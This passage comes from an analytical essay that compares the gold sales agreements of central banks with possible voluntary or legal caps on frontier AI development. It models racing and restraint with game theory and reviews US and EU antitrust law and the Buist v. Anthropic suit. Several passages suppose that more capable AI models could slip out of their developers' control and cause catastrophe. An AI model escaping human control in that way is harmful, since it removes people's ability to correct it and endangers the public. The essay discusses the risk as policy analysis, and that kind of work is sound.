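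The signatories might instead have wanted to be free to sell. Manly quotes the ECB's governing council, which said the decision was "without prejudice to each national central bank's competences" over its own gold. This sounds like permission to sell, but a committee of central banks would say something similar whether or not its members planned to sell.

Both explanations can be checked against the signatories' gold holdings, which should have risen after September 2019 if they had wanted to buy and fallen if they had wanted to sell. The figures below come from the World Gold Council's tables of official holdings, as republished by the German gold news site Goldreporter (2019, 2025). Most are for July 2019 and September 2025.

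| Holder | 2019 (tonnes) | 2025 (tonnes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3,366.8 | 3,350.3 | −16.5 |
| Italy | 2,451.8 | 2,451.8 | 0 |
| France | 2,436.1 | 2,437.0 | +0.9 |
| Switzerland | 1,040.0 | 1,039.9 | −0.1 |
| Netherlands | 612.5 | 612.5 | 0 |
| ECB | 504.8 | 506.5 | +1.7 |
| Finland | 49.1 | 43.8 | −5.3 |
| Ireland | 6.0 | 12.0 | +6.0 |
| All signatories of the fourth agreement | 11,942 | 11,931 | −11 |

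In six years the former signatories' combined holdings fell by about 0.1 percent. Ireland doubled its gold, but it had very little to begin with. Germany's holdings fell the most, and the World Gold Council attributes the German central bank's recent small declines to minting coins. The euro area's total rose to about 10,808 tonnes in 2026, but nearly all of the increase was gold that Bulgaria already owned when it adopted the euro.

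These figures are strong evidence against the idea that the central banks ended the agreement so they could trade more freely. The figures can't rule out a secret agreement, which could have continued after 2019, but Manly's theory was that it was ending.

The table shows only net changes, so it misses one large sale. The Banque de France (2026) disclosed that it had sold 129 tonnes held in New York, because the bars did not meet the modern standard of purity, and bought the same weight of better gold in Europe. The sale produced an exceptional gain of €11 billion and helped turn a loss of €7.7 billion in 2024 into a profit of €8.1 billion in 2025. A French sale of that size would have alarmed the market in 1999. This time the bank replaced all the gold it sold, even though it had a strong financial reason to sell.

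### Central bank gold from 2019 to 2026

The former signatories had a good opportunity to sell. Gold rose from about $1,430 an ounce in July 2019 to $3,825 in September 2025 and reached a record in January 2026. Other central banks were also buying enough to have absorbed large sales. They bought an average of 473 tonnes a year between 2010 and 2021, more than 1,000 tonnes in each of the next three years and 863 in 2025, according to the World Gold Council's *Central bank net purchases surged in Q4, up 6% q/q to 230t*. Poland, which was never a signatory, was the largest buyer in both 2024 and 2025. By the end of 2025 gold made up about 27 percent of global reserves, up from 20 percent a year earlier, and had overtaken US government bonds, as Kitco News reported in *Central banks see gold as the reserve asset of choice* (2026). Most of the increase in gold's share came from the higher price.

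A harder test came in 2026, when gold lost about a quarter of its value after the conflict between the United States and Iran began in late February, because higher energy prices made traders expect higher interest rates, according to *全球央行，扫货黄金* (2026) by the Chinese news agency 财联社. In the 1990s a falling price had given central banks a reason to sell before it fell further, but this time they bought more. Net official purchases reached 321 tonnes in the third quarter, 42 percent more than a year earlier, according to Yicai Global's *Central Banks' Gold Purchases, Gold ETF Inflows Support Global Gold Demand* (2026).

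Totals for recent quarters are rough, because central banks do not disclose all their purchases. Nearly two thirds of the official buying in 2026 is a consultancy's estimate, based on trade statistics and other sources. The World Gold Council has cut its figure for the first quarter from 244 tonnes to 57 (*Central Banks*, 2026). The former signatories report their holdings, so this uncertainty hardly affects the evidence about them.

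Some central banks did sell heavily. Turkey sold or lent 130 tonnes in early 2026 after the war began, according to Private Banker International's *Gold overtakes US Treasuries as top global reserve asset*, and Russia and Azerbaijan's state oil fund also sold. None of them had signed the gold agreements. Turkey had been a large buyer only a few years earlier, so a central bank that wants to hold gold can quickly change course when it needs money. The former signatories have not needed to raise money this way since 2019, but no agreement would now limit their sales if they did.

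### Obsolescence and collapse

The gold agreements became obsolete because no signatory wanted to exceed the cap any more. Several other output caps have instead collapsed when their members overproduced.

How much of the ceiling the parties use often indicates whether they will let an agreement lapse or it will collapse. The gold signatories used all of the first ceiling, less of the second and hardly any of the third. (BullionVault puts use of the third at barely 10 percent, which is roughly the figure one gets by including the IMF's sales on the open market.) Before a collapse, one would expect production to reach the limit and then exceed it. Low use is an ambiguous sign, though, because a ceiling that was too high from the start would also go mostly unused.

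For an AI cap to become obsolete as the gold agreements did, frontier developers would have to stop wanting to train more capable models faster than the cap allowed. This could happen if each new generation of models brought in too little extra revenue to cover its cost, or if developers came to believe that they would lose control of anything much more capable. Governments would also have to stop seeing a military or economic advantage in faster progress. Developers outside the cap would have to lose interest in going faster too, since one ambitious rival could make the others want to speed up again.

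There is little sign of this in 2026. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei calls "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a full stop or pause, partly because AI has great benefits and partly because authoritarian states might build it first. More capable models would probably strengthen both reasons, whereas central banks did not earn more from gold by selling it faster.

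AI developers want to go faster partly because they fear their rivals. Axios reported that Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. The first gold agreement reduced a similar fear among sellers. A cap that included every serious competitor might do the same for AI developers, but they would still want the benefits of better models.

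An AI cap could also become unnecessary if faster progress stopped being dangerous, even if developers were as eager as ever to move quickly. This is closer to what Amodei wants from pacing. Researchers would need reliable ways to align and secure models well beyond the current ones, and to check that these worked. The nearest equivalent for gold is the ECB's argument that the market could now absorb large sales. The former signatories never tested that argument, because they no longer wanted to sell.

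People disagree about how long this would take. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that reducing the risk to a very low level would require many years of slowdown, probably under an international agreement. He does not think researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. He reads Amodei as more optimistic about what a slowdown within the United States could achieve. If Lifland is right, an AI cap would have to hold for many years against developers who badly wanted to exceed it. The gold ceiling restrained sales for about eight years at most, and for part of that time the central banks were losing interest in selling.

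## Checking whether each party gains when all hold back

A voluntary cap lasts only while each signatory does better by keeping to it than by leaving. This comparison is easier to calculate for gold than for AI, so we start with the central banks.

### What selling costs the seller

A hypothetical central bank owns 3,000 tonnes of gold and sells 100, which lowers the price by 2 percent. The 2,900 tonnes it keeps lose the value of 58 tonnes at the old price, more than half of what the bank sold. A bank with only 300 tonnes that made the same sale would lose 4 tonnes' worth on the 200 it kept. A large holder therefore has a reason of its own to sell slowly, while a small one has hardly any.

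Most of the loss from a sale still falls on other holders, as it did when Britain sold. Suppose that eleven banks with 3,000 tonnes each all sell 100, and that each sale lowers the price by 2 percent of its original level. The price falls by 22 percent, and each bank's remaining gold loses value equal to 638 tonnes at the original price, of which its own sale causes only 58. If every bank valued the switch from gold into bonds at between 58 and 638 tonnes, each would sell regardless of what the others did, but all eleven would be better off if none sold.

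The 2 percent is a guess, and probably a high one for ordinary news. At 0.25 percent, the upper limit in the BIS's event study for the average effect of bad news, the bank loses only about 7 tonnes' worth by selling alone, roughly what the proceeds might earn in interest in a year or two. The loss is also smaller if the bank plans to sell only 500 of its 3,000 tonnes and ignores paper losses on the rest. It then counts the loss only on the 400 tonnes it has yet to sell, which at 2 percent is 8 tonnes' worth instead of 58. Self-interest alone was therefore a weak restraint on the central banks, and an agreement could strengthen it.

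### What a developer's output devalues

A frontier developer has no stock of finished goods that loses value when it releases a better model. Its older models become less attractive, but many of their users move to the new one. Rivals bear much of the loss in value, which gives the developer a reason to go faster.

For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent to a central bank's gold reserves is its own future profits. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms whose profits rise with their own capability and fall with their rival's. The firms have a reason to slow down only because going too fast risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. They ignore harm to anyone else, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if they took it into account.

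This motive is less dependable than a large gold holder's, because a developer has to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, while a central bank can look up the gold price the day after a sale.

Another difference is that a central bank that does not sell this year still has the same gold next year, while a developer that holds back has a model that loses value as its rivals improve theirs. A more capable model can also help build its successor, whereas selling one gold bar does not make the next easier to sell. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a regular test in which the company's model Claude tries to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The test suggests how a small lead could grow, although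 people still chose its goal.

### When later rounds make restraint pay

The eleven banks were in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by breaking away, whatever the others do, but all do better if everyone holds back than if everyone breaks away. They all break away if they face this choice only once, but when they face it repeatedly, each has to consider what the others will do next time.

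Suppose two developers decide in every round whether to hold back. If both do, each receives R. A developer that breaks away while the other holds back receives T, the temptation payoff, for one round. After that, both race and each receives P per round. Let w, between 0 and 1, be the weight a developer gives to the next round relative to the present one. This weight is lower if the developer is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round.

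Holding back forever is worth R + wR + w²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − w). Breaking away is worth T + wP/(1 − w). Multiplying both by (1 − w) shows that restraint pays if

R ≥ (1 − w)T + wP, or equivalently w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the weight must be at least 2/4, or 0.5. A developer with a weight of 0.9 gets 30 by holding back and 14 by breaking away, so it holds back. At a weight of 0.4 it gets 5 by holding back and about 5.7 by breaking away. A larger temptation demands more patience: the required weight is 0.75 if T is 9 and 0.9 if T is 21. (T also grows with the time that a breach goes unnoticed.)

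Central banks probably gave future gains a weight close to 1, valuing them almost as much as immediate ones. They expected to exist and to own gold for decades, and a breach would have gained them a slightly better price on a few hundred tonnes. A developer that has to raise money within the year, or expects the race to end within three years, would give future gains a much lower weight.

### A lead that lasts

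The condition assumes that a developer that breaks away falls back to P once the others respond. If it wins a lasting lead instead, it might receive 4 in every later round. At a weight of 0.9, breaking away is then worth 41, while holding back is still worth 30. No weight on the future makes holding back the better choice, because breaking away gives the developer more than R in every round. If the breach decides the race outright, the others have no later round in which to punish it. The weight on the future is then in effect zero, and restraint fails whenever T is larger than R.

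A partial lead has a milder effect. If the developer received 2 in each later round instead of 1, the required weight would rise from 0.5 to about 0.67.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any arms control agreement in a tight race would be extremely unstable, because being months behind "could mean being permanently left behind" (quoted in the LessWrong post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*). The experience of American developers so far supports this only weakly, since none has kept a lead for good. That could change if AI takes over more of the research, because the leading developer could then use its better AI to extend its lead.

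Breaking the agreement is not always worthwhile, even when it gives a firm a lasting lead, because the race that follows may destroy what the firm has won. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models safety research as advancing at a steady speed, while each firm can advance faster or slower. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability passes the level that safety research can handle. Pacing means keeping capability exactly at that level.

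In one of the paper's examples, safety research moves at half the firms' maximum speed. Two firms that race together then see their profits grow 0.5 faster per unit of time than two firms that pace together. A firm that raced while its rival's path stayed the same would see its own profits grow 1.0 faster. These two numbers decide what happens:

- If racing brings disaster at a rate below 0.5, both firms earn more by racing, and no agreement to pace will last.
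- Between 0.5 and 1.0, they earn more by pacing together, and each can hold the other to it by threatening to race forever after any departure. But if both expect a race, they will race.
- Above 1.0, mutual racing is no longer stable, because a leading firm would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that always raced.

At a rate of 0.9, two evenly matched firms each earn 0.40 per unit of starting profit if both pace and 0.34 if both race. A firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing too. Faster safety research makes agreement easier. If safety research moves at nine tenths of the maximum speed, the two thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because firms that pace give up little growth.

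Nobody has measured these rates for real developers. The basic model also assumes that each firm sees and reacts to the other's moves immediately, so a firm that breaks the agreement gains almost nothing before its rival responds.

In some races everyone prefers racing, so there is no dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two companies choose safe or unsafe development in each round. An unsafe choice moves a company forward 1.5 steps and a safe one moves it 1, according to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which uses the same game. In any single round, the companies receive 2 each if both choose unsafe development and 1 each if both choose safe development. But unsafe choices build up a risk that a company will lose everything at the end. Over the whole race, two companies that always choose safe development earn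 59 each on average, while two that always choose unsafe development earn 68 each multiplied by the chance of escaping that loss. Racing is therefore worse for both once the risk exceeds about 13 percent. As the title of the experiment suggests, players who fell behind turned to unsafe choices, so the trailing developer may be the hardest to keep inside a cap.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Each firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI if there are few enough competitors, but above a critical number, firms race even though each expects to lose by reaching it.

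### The case for an assurance problem

In an assurance problem, also called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma, each party prefers to hold back if the others do, and breaks away only because it fears that they won't. It differs from a prisoner's dilemma in one payoff, the temptation, which is what a party gets by breaking away while the others hold back. The table shows one developer's payoffs, where S is its payoff when it alone holds back.

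| | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance problem |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back (R) | 3 | 3 |
| It breaks away, the other holds back (T) | 5 | 2 |
| Both race (P) | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back, the other races (S) | 0 | 0 |

With the assurance payoffs, a developer that is sure its rival will hold back has no reason to cheat, even if they will never meet again. A developer that is unsure does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is at least (P − S)/(R − T + P − S), which is 50 percent here. If the payoff from being left behind were −7 instead of 0, the threshold would be 89 percent. Two developers that both want restraint can therefore still end up racing.

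At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that he would prefer it, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and assume that a firm that stops cannot start again. When the risk is low compared with the profit from further development, each firm continues whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, each prefers to stop if and only if the other stops. The outcome then depends on how confident each firm is that its rival is rational and would stop too. If the firms have little confidence, they always race until disaster strikes. If they have moderate confidence, they may stop at once or race to the end. If they are very confident, a permanent race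 becomes very unlikely.

The LessWrong post calculates how high the risk must be to turn one game into the other. In its model, two sides choose whether to build superintelligent AI. If neither builds it, nothing changes. If one does, it gains what the other loses, unless it loses control of the AI, in which case both suffer doom. A side no longer gains by building alone once the probability of doom reaches 1/(1 + k), where k is the ratio of the harm from doom to the gain from winning. If the harm equals the gain, the threshold is 50 percent. If the harm is nine times the gain, the threshold is 10 percent, and the post notes that Amodei and Musk have both put the probability of doom at 10 percent or more.

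Just above the threshold, each side still needs a lot of trust in the other. Using the post's payoffs, with doom nine times as bad as winning is good, a side that puts the probability of doom at 12 percent should hold back only if it is about 81 percent sure the other will too. At a probability of 20 percent, it needs to be about 44 percent sure. How badly a side would suffer by losing the race affects how much trust it needs, but not which game it is in.

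One reader replied that winning could be as good as doom is bad, and that a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing might personally want to hurry. A more serious problem for a cap is that developers decide about one model at a time, while the post treats superintelligence as a single decision. If a developer thinks its next model would win the race but carries a 0.1 percent risk of doom, it will be tempted to build the model even if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. Most individual steps can therefore look like prisoner's dilemmas even if the race as a whole is an assurance problem.

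Much of the other work on this question concerns governments. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the United States and China face an assurance problem over superintelligence, because a race risks war, loss of control and damage to democracy at home. In its illustrative example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both cooperate and 2 if it defects alone, so a country needs to be only about 11 percent sure that the other will cooperate. The paper also describes a case in which the American government would build superintelligence, because it sees a 10 percent risk of losing control of its own and a 20 percent chance that China would build one if the United States did not.

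*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows for differences between the two countries. It sets the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 percent, based on surveys of researchers, and varies how severe the catastrophe would be. If it is severe enough, both countries pause. If it is less severe, an agreement may depend on trust, the leader may pause while the laggard races, or both may race. Both racing is most common when the two are nearly level, which is roughly the position of the leading American developers. A smaller prize for the winner widens the range in which both would pause. Companies may behave differently from states, since a company's owners can lose only what they invested, unless the disaster reaches them personally.

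### Evidence that would separate the two cases

In July 2026, Axios called the AI companies' situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma", because a company that slows down alone risks defeat. The same risk exists in an assurance problem. In both columns of the table, if its rivals race, a developer gets 0 for holding back and 1 for joining them. The employees' statement about pressure not to slow down alone, whose signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026), is also consistent with either game. Telling the games apart requires knowing what a developer would do if its rivals had stopped.

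In June 2026 Anthropic supported a pause on condition that several well-resourced developers in several countries stopped on the same terms, according to Fortune (2026). Lawfare quotes the company as saying it expected that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier verifiably did so. But a company risks little by making such an offer when nobody expects the condition to be met. The AI researcher Gary Marcus said that Anthropic wanted people to discuss "an option they don't actually plan to take", Outlook Business reported.

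A more demanding test would be to ask each developer to sign a commitment that specified a quantity, a starting date and access for inspectors, and that took effect automatically once named rivals had signed. A developer in an assurance problem would lose little by signing, since it wants to hold back if its rivals do. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would probably sign only if it could still cheat, so objections to inspection would suggest that it was in one. Some objections might be honest, such as concern for trade secrets, and a designer could try to address those and see whether the developer then signed.

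A developer's sacrifices are better evidence of what it wants than its statements. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz replied that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not, and that by trying to lead the industry it also induces others to race. Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining is some evidence that it wants everyone to hold back, because even in an assurance problem a developer has no reason to slow down while its rivals race. But the delay may have sacrificed little, or been a signal meant to persuade the others. The other developers' behavior during those six weeks would be more informative. If they slow down too, they were probably racing partly out of fear of Anthropic. If they use the time to catch up or pull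 ahead, they are tempted to race even when a rival holds back.

Parties to the same agreement can differ in whether they gain when all hold back. After 2004, France's central bank sold heavily while Germany's sold hardly any gold. The ceiling still protected France from a rush of sales by the others, so fear of other sellers cannot easily explain its sales. Germany's central bank evidently did not need a cap to keep its gold. Frontier developers may differ as much, so the designer of a cap should ask each one separately how much it would gain from a few months' lead, how long that lead would last, and how likely it thinks a disaster is. The developers' internal forecasts and risk assessments would help answer these questions, as would records of how quickly customers left a model after a rival released a better one.

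## Finding a lawful way to agree

A commitment that takes effect once named rivals have signed would help show which developers want restraint. In the United States, it might also expose every signatory to a lawsuit or even a criminal charge, because competition law is harshest on rivals who agree to produce less. Central banks could make such a promise openly because they are public bodies, but companies that copied their statement would not have that protection.

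### Why central banks could announce a ceiling

The Washington Agreement had much the same effect as a cartel. Fifteen large holders limited their sales, and the gold price jumped. If fifteen mining companies had issued the same statement, their customers could have sued them for the extra cost.

The central banks, however, were carrying out a public task. The EU treaty lists holding and managing official reserves among the basic tasks of the ECB and the national central banks. The statute attached to the treaty requires the ECB to approve the larger reserve transactions of euro-area central banks, so some coordination was already part of their job. EU competition rules apply only to "undertakings", which the EU's Court of Justice defines as bodies engaged in economic activity. The court excludes bodies when they are exercising public powers. Selling gold bars for dollars could arguably count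 as economic activity, but no court appears to have ruled on this for the gold agreements.

American law gives foreign states and their central banks immunity from many lawsuits, but they can be sued over some commercial activity. The closest precedent concerns the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), whose members coordinate their oil production. An American machinists' union sued OPEC and its members in 1978 for fixing the oil price. A federal court in California dismissed the case, partly because it considered a state's control over its own oil a governmental act. In 1981 an appeals court upheld the dismissal on the different ground that American judges should not rule on the official acts of foreign governments.

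### What the law forbids companies to agree

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute since 1890, bans every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Nearly every contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints, which they identify in two ways.

Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning that courts presume they do harm and hear no justification for them. The standard examples are agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. If private sellers had set a ceiling of 400 tonnes a year on gold sales, it would almost certainly have been illegal per se. The Justice Department can prosecute such agreements as crimes, with prison sentences of up to ten years.

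Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which has three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition.
2. The defendants show that it also has a benefit for competition, such as a better product.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

Developers would want a court to use the rule of reason. They could argue that a slowdown tied to safety is nothing like a plain limit on output. Their opponents would answer that AI companies compete mainly by improving their models, so an agreement to improve them more slowly is a limit on output.

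Even under the rule of reason, safety is an awkward defence. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this in 1978, holding that a defendant may not argue that competition itself is dangerous, because Congress has already decided in favour of competition. Developers would therefore have to show that their agreement improves competition, for example by giving customers reliability that they want and that no company could afford to offer alone. That argument works better for faulty products than for loss of control over AI, which would mostly harm people who are not the developers' customers.

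European law is at least as explicit. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between undertakings that restrict competition, including those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". That wording would cover caps on both training and deployment. The article allows an exception if an agreement promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes only the restrictions needed to achieve these aims and leaves substantial competition in place.

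The European Commission has ruled both for and against agreements between competitors. In 1999 it approved an agreement among washing-machine makers with more than 90 percent of the European market to stop making their least energy-efficient models. The Commission counted the benefit to the environment as well as the savings on customers' electricity bills. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. The washing-machine decision offers some hope to developers that want to agree to withhold unsafe models, though in that case the customers themselves saved money.

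### Buist v. Anthropic

American courts may soon have to apply these rules to AI. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business, in the federal court for Northern California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of section 1 (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that the plaintiffs are AI users in Florida and California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all paid subscribers in the country.

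The complaint contains no leaked emails, minutes or confidential witnesses. It relies on what executives and employees said in public:

- The plaintiffs say coordination began to take shape in July, when senior employees of several developers signed the statement on pacing.
- The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay of 12 September as an offer, and the replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis as acceptance.
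- Two days later Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or for legislation.
- The day after that, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

Amodei had written that some safety conversations between companies would need a narrow waiver. As Stan explains, the plaintiffs present this request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. Lawyers who advise developers will probably conclude that even discussing the legal problem in public is risky.

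The plaintiffs claim that a slowdown harms subscribers by making paid subscriptions less valuable. As an invented example, suppose that a subscription costs $20 a month and that slower progress takes 5 percent off its value. Each subscriber then loses $1 a month. Successful plaintiffs under the Sherman Act receive three times their loss, so ten million subscribers would be owed $360 million for one year. Proving the loss in value would be hard, since the plaintiffs would have to show how good the models would have been without the alleged agreement. They are also asking for an injunction, a court order that would forbid the companies to coordinate.

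The plaintiffs do not object to each company deciding on its own to slow down (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Nor do they oppose the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and after the engineers' case they do not need to, because a sincere fear of competition is no defence. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, even argues that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety.

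The case is weakest on whether there was an agreement, since the chief executives' replies named no quantity or date. An executive can endorse a proposal without promising rivals to carry it out. Lehane's remark may be more useful to the plaintiffs because it confirms private contact, but working together on safety is not the same as agreeing on a pace. If the case goes ahead, the plaintiffs' lawyers could demand internal records of what the companies discussed in those weeks.

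The companies did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the complaint.

### The request for an exemption

Amodei had suggested a narrow waiver, but according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption from antitrust liability that would let them coordinate a slowdown. A moat is a business advantage that keeps competitors out, so the administration was accusing the companies of using safety to protect their position.

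Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal competition agencies, was also suspicious of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking exemptions that would let them agree on limits. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubted their sincerity. The two requests are compatible, since a company that wants everyone to slow down could accept either. But the government sets the limit under regulation, whereas the companies could set it themselves under an exemption.

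Congress was less hostile, at least for a time. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in 2026. The Buist plaintiffs stated in their September complaint that Congress had enacted no exemption.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow the release of new AI capabilities needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted the agencies to publish guidance. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes them anonymously.

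They disagreed about why. One thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation, and warned of "a long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another objected that this would invite agencies and courts to weigh lost competition against safety, which the engineers' case arguably forbids and they lack the expertise to do. This expert preferred guidance because an agency can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law. A third conceded that without an exemption, fear of lawsuits may discourage useful cooperation, but found that acceptable. At least one would accept an exemption, and thought any explicit coordination would need either an exemption or guidance.

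The objection about weighing safety is the most serious one for anyone designing a cap. If courts cannot count safety as a benefit, the rule of reason will protect only agreements that also help competition, and an agreement meant mainly to slow everyone down will rarely do that.

### Routes that need no new law

Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. His *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* describes several existing avenues that offer different degrees of protection and oversight. Joint safety work is easier to defend than a joint ceiling, though, and the routes below differ in how close they come to a ceiling.

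The safest approach is for each developer to decide separately. Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a company may slow down whenever it likes, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next pretraining run. It may do so in the hope that others will follow. Courts call this conscious parallelism, and it is lawful unless there is further evidence of an agreement. But a company that acts alone has no assurance that its rivals will slow down too, which a cap is supposed to provide. Conditional offers bring more assurance but also more legal risk. "We will stop if you stop" invites rivals to agree, and the FTC has acted against companies that invited competitors to raise prices, even when nobody accepted.

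Shared safety standards give developers more room to agree. Competitors in many industries write technical standards together, and courts usually judge these under the rule of reason. Developers could agree on how to test models for dangerous abilities, or on how securely to store model parameters, and each could then meet the standard at its own speed. A demanding standard would slow everyone down as a side effect. A standard that set a maximum amount of training compute would be much harder to defend, because it would effectively be an output limit.

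Standards can also hurt competitors. In the 1980s American makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit in its model electrical code. They won the vote, but a plastic manufacturer sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court held that the steel company in the case was not immune from antitrust liability. AI developers would face less legal risk if outsiders with no stake in the result wrote the standard.

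The White House Accord encourages its signatories to meet and set standards, but a president's encouragement does not protect them from lawsuits. In the 1930s oil companies bought up surplus petrol to keep it off the market and argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that such approval gave no immunity unless Congress had authorized it.

A company can describe its plans to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to sue. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. One of the Chamber's experts thought a letter "well suited to the issue" but wished for more confidence in today's agencies. A letter could cover a detailed standard or a plan for exchanging safety information. It does not bind courts, foreign authorities or private plaintiffs, so a favourable letter would not have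 prevented the Buist case. The department can also change its mind, and it is unlikely to approve an explicit ceiling while the administration calls the idea moat-digging.

### Permission from Congress

A statutory exemption is the only one of these routes that would let developers copy the Washington Agreement closely, with a numerical ceiling and a quota for each signatory. It would also stop private lawsuits over the conduct it covered. Congress has granted exemptions before, including one for farmers who sell through cooperatives.

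The Defense Production Act comes close to what the developers want. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies when it considers the agreements necessary for national defence, and it gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that an agreement that restricts competition less would not serve the purpose. Federal officials used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Whether slowing AI down counts as helping national defence is debatable, since some in Washington think faster AI development would be the better defence. The administration that holds this power has also dismissed the companies' request.

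Even with an exemption, a developer that preferred to race could decline to sign the agreement, and American law would not protect the signatories from the European Commission. A broadly drafted exemption might also let developers discuss prices or divide customers under the pretext of safety. Congress could reduce that danger by excluding those subjects, having officials attend the meetings and ending the exemption after a few years.

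### A limit imposed by law

Competition law does not forbid output limits set by the government. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld a Californian programme that kept much of the state's raisin crop off the open market to support its price. Growers who agreed to do this privately would have broken the Sherman Act, but the Act does not prevent a state from requiring it. Companies may also lobby together for such a law, even if it would hurt their competitors.

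Amodei proposed legislation of this kind in his November 2026 essay. It has five principles, which Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, describes in more detail:

1. Developers would assess the risks of every frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally, even if they never release it.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would check models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government could block a training run as well as a release.
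3. The outside evaluators that Amodei proposed in September would become a legal requirement.
4. A speed limit would make developers wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days, as Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes, whereas Anthropic has set itself 14.
5. A qualified agency would hold back models that reached a given level of capability without matching safety and security.

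The fourth and fifth would directly limit the pace of progress, the fourth by setting a delay and the fifth by setting a condition that a developer can meet by doing more safety work. Neither resembles the gold agreements' cap on tonnes sold. In September Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power that companies use for capabilities research, which would have been closer to that cap. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer.

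Parekh points out that the second and fifth principles together come close to a licence to train. They would also bind developers that never wanted a cap, which no voluntary agreement can do.

A few hours after Amodei published his essay, Altman and Brockman published their own. They called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but proposed no role for government and no enforcement. If OpenAI wants its competitors to agree to those limits, it will need one of the other legal routes.

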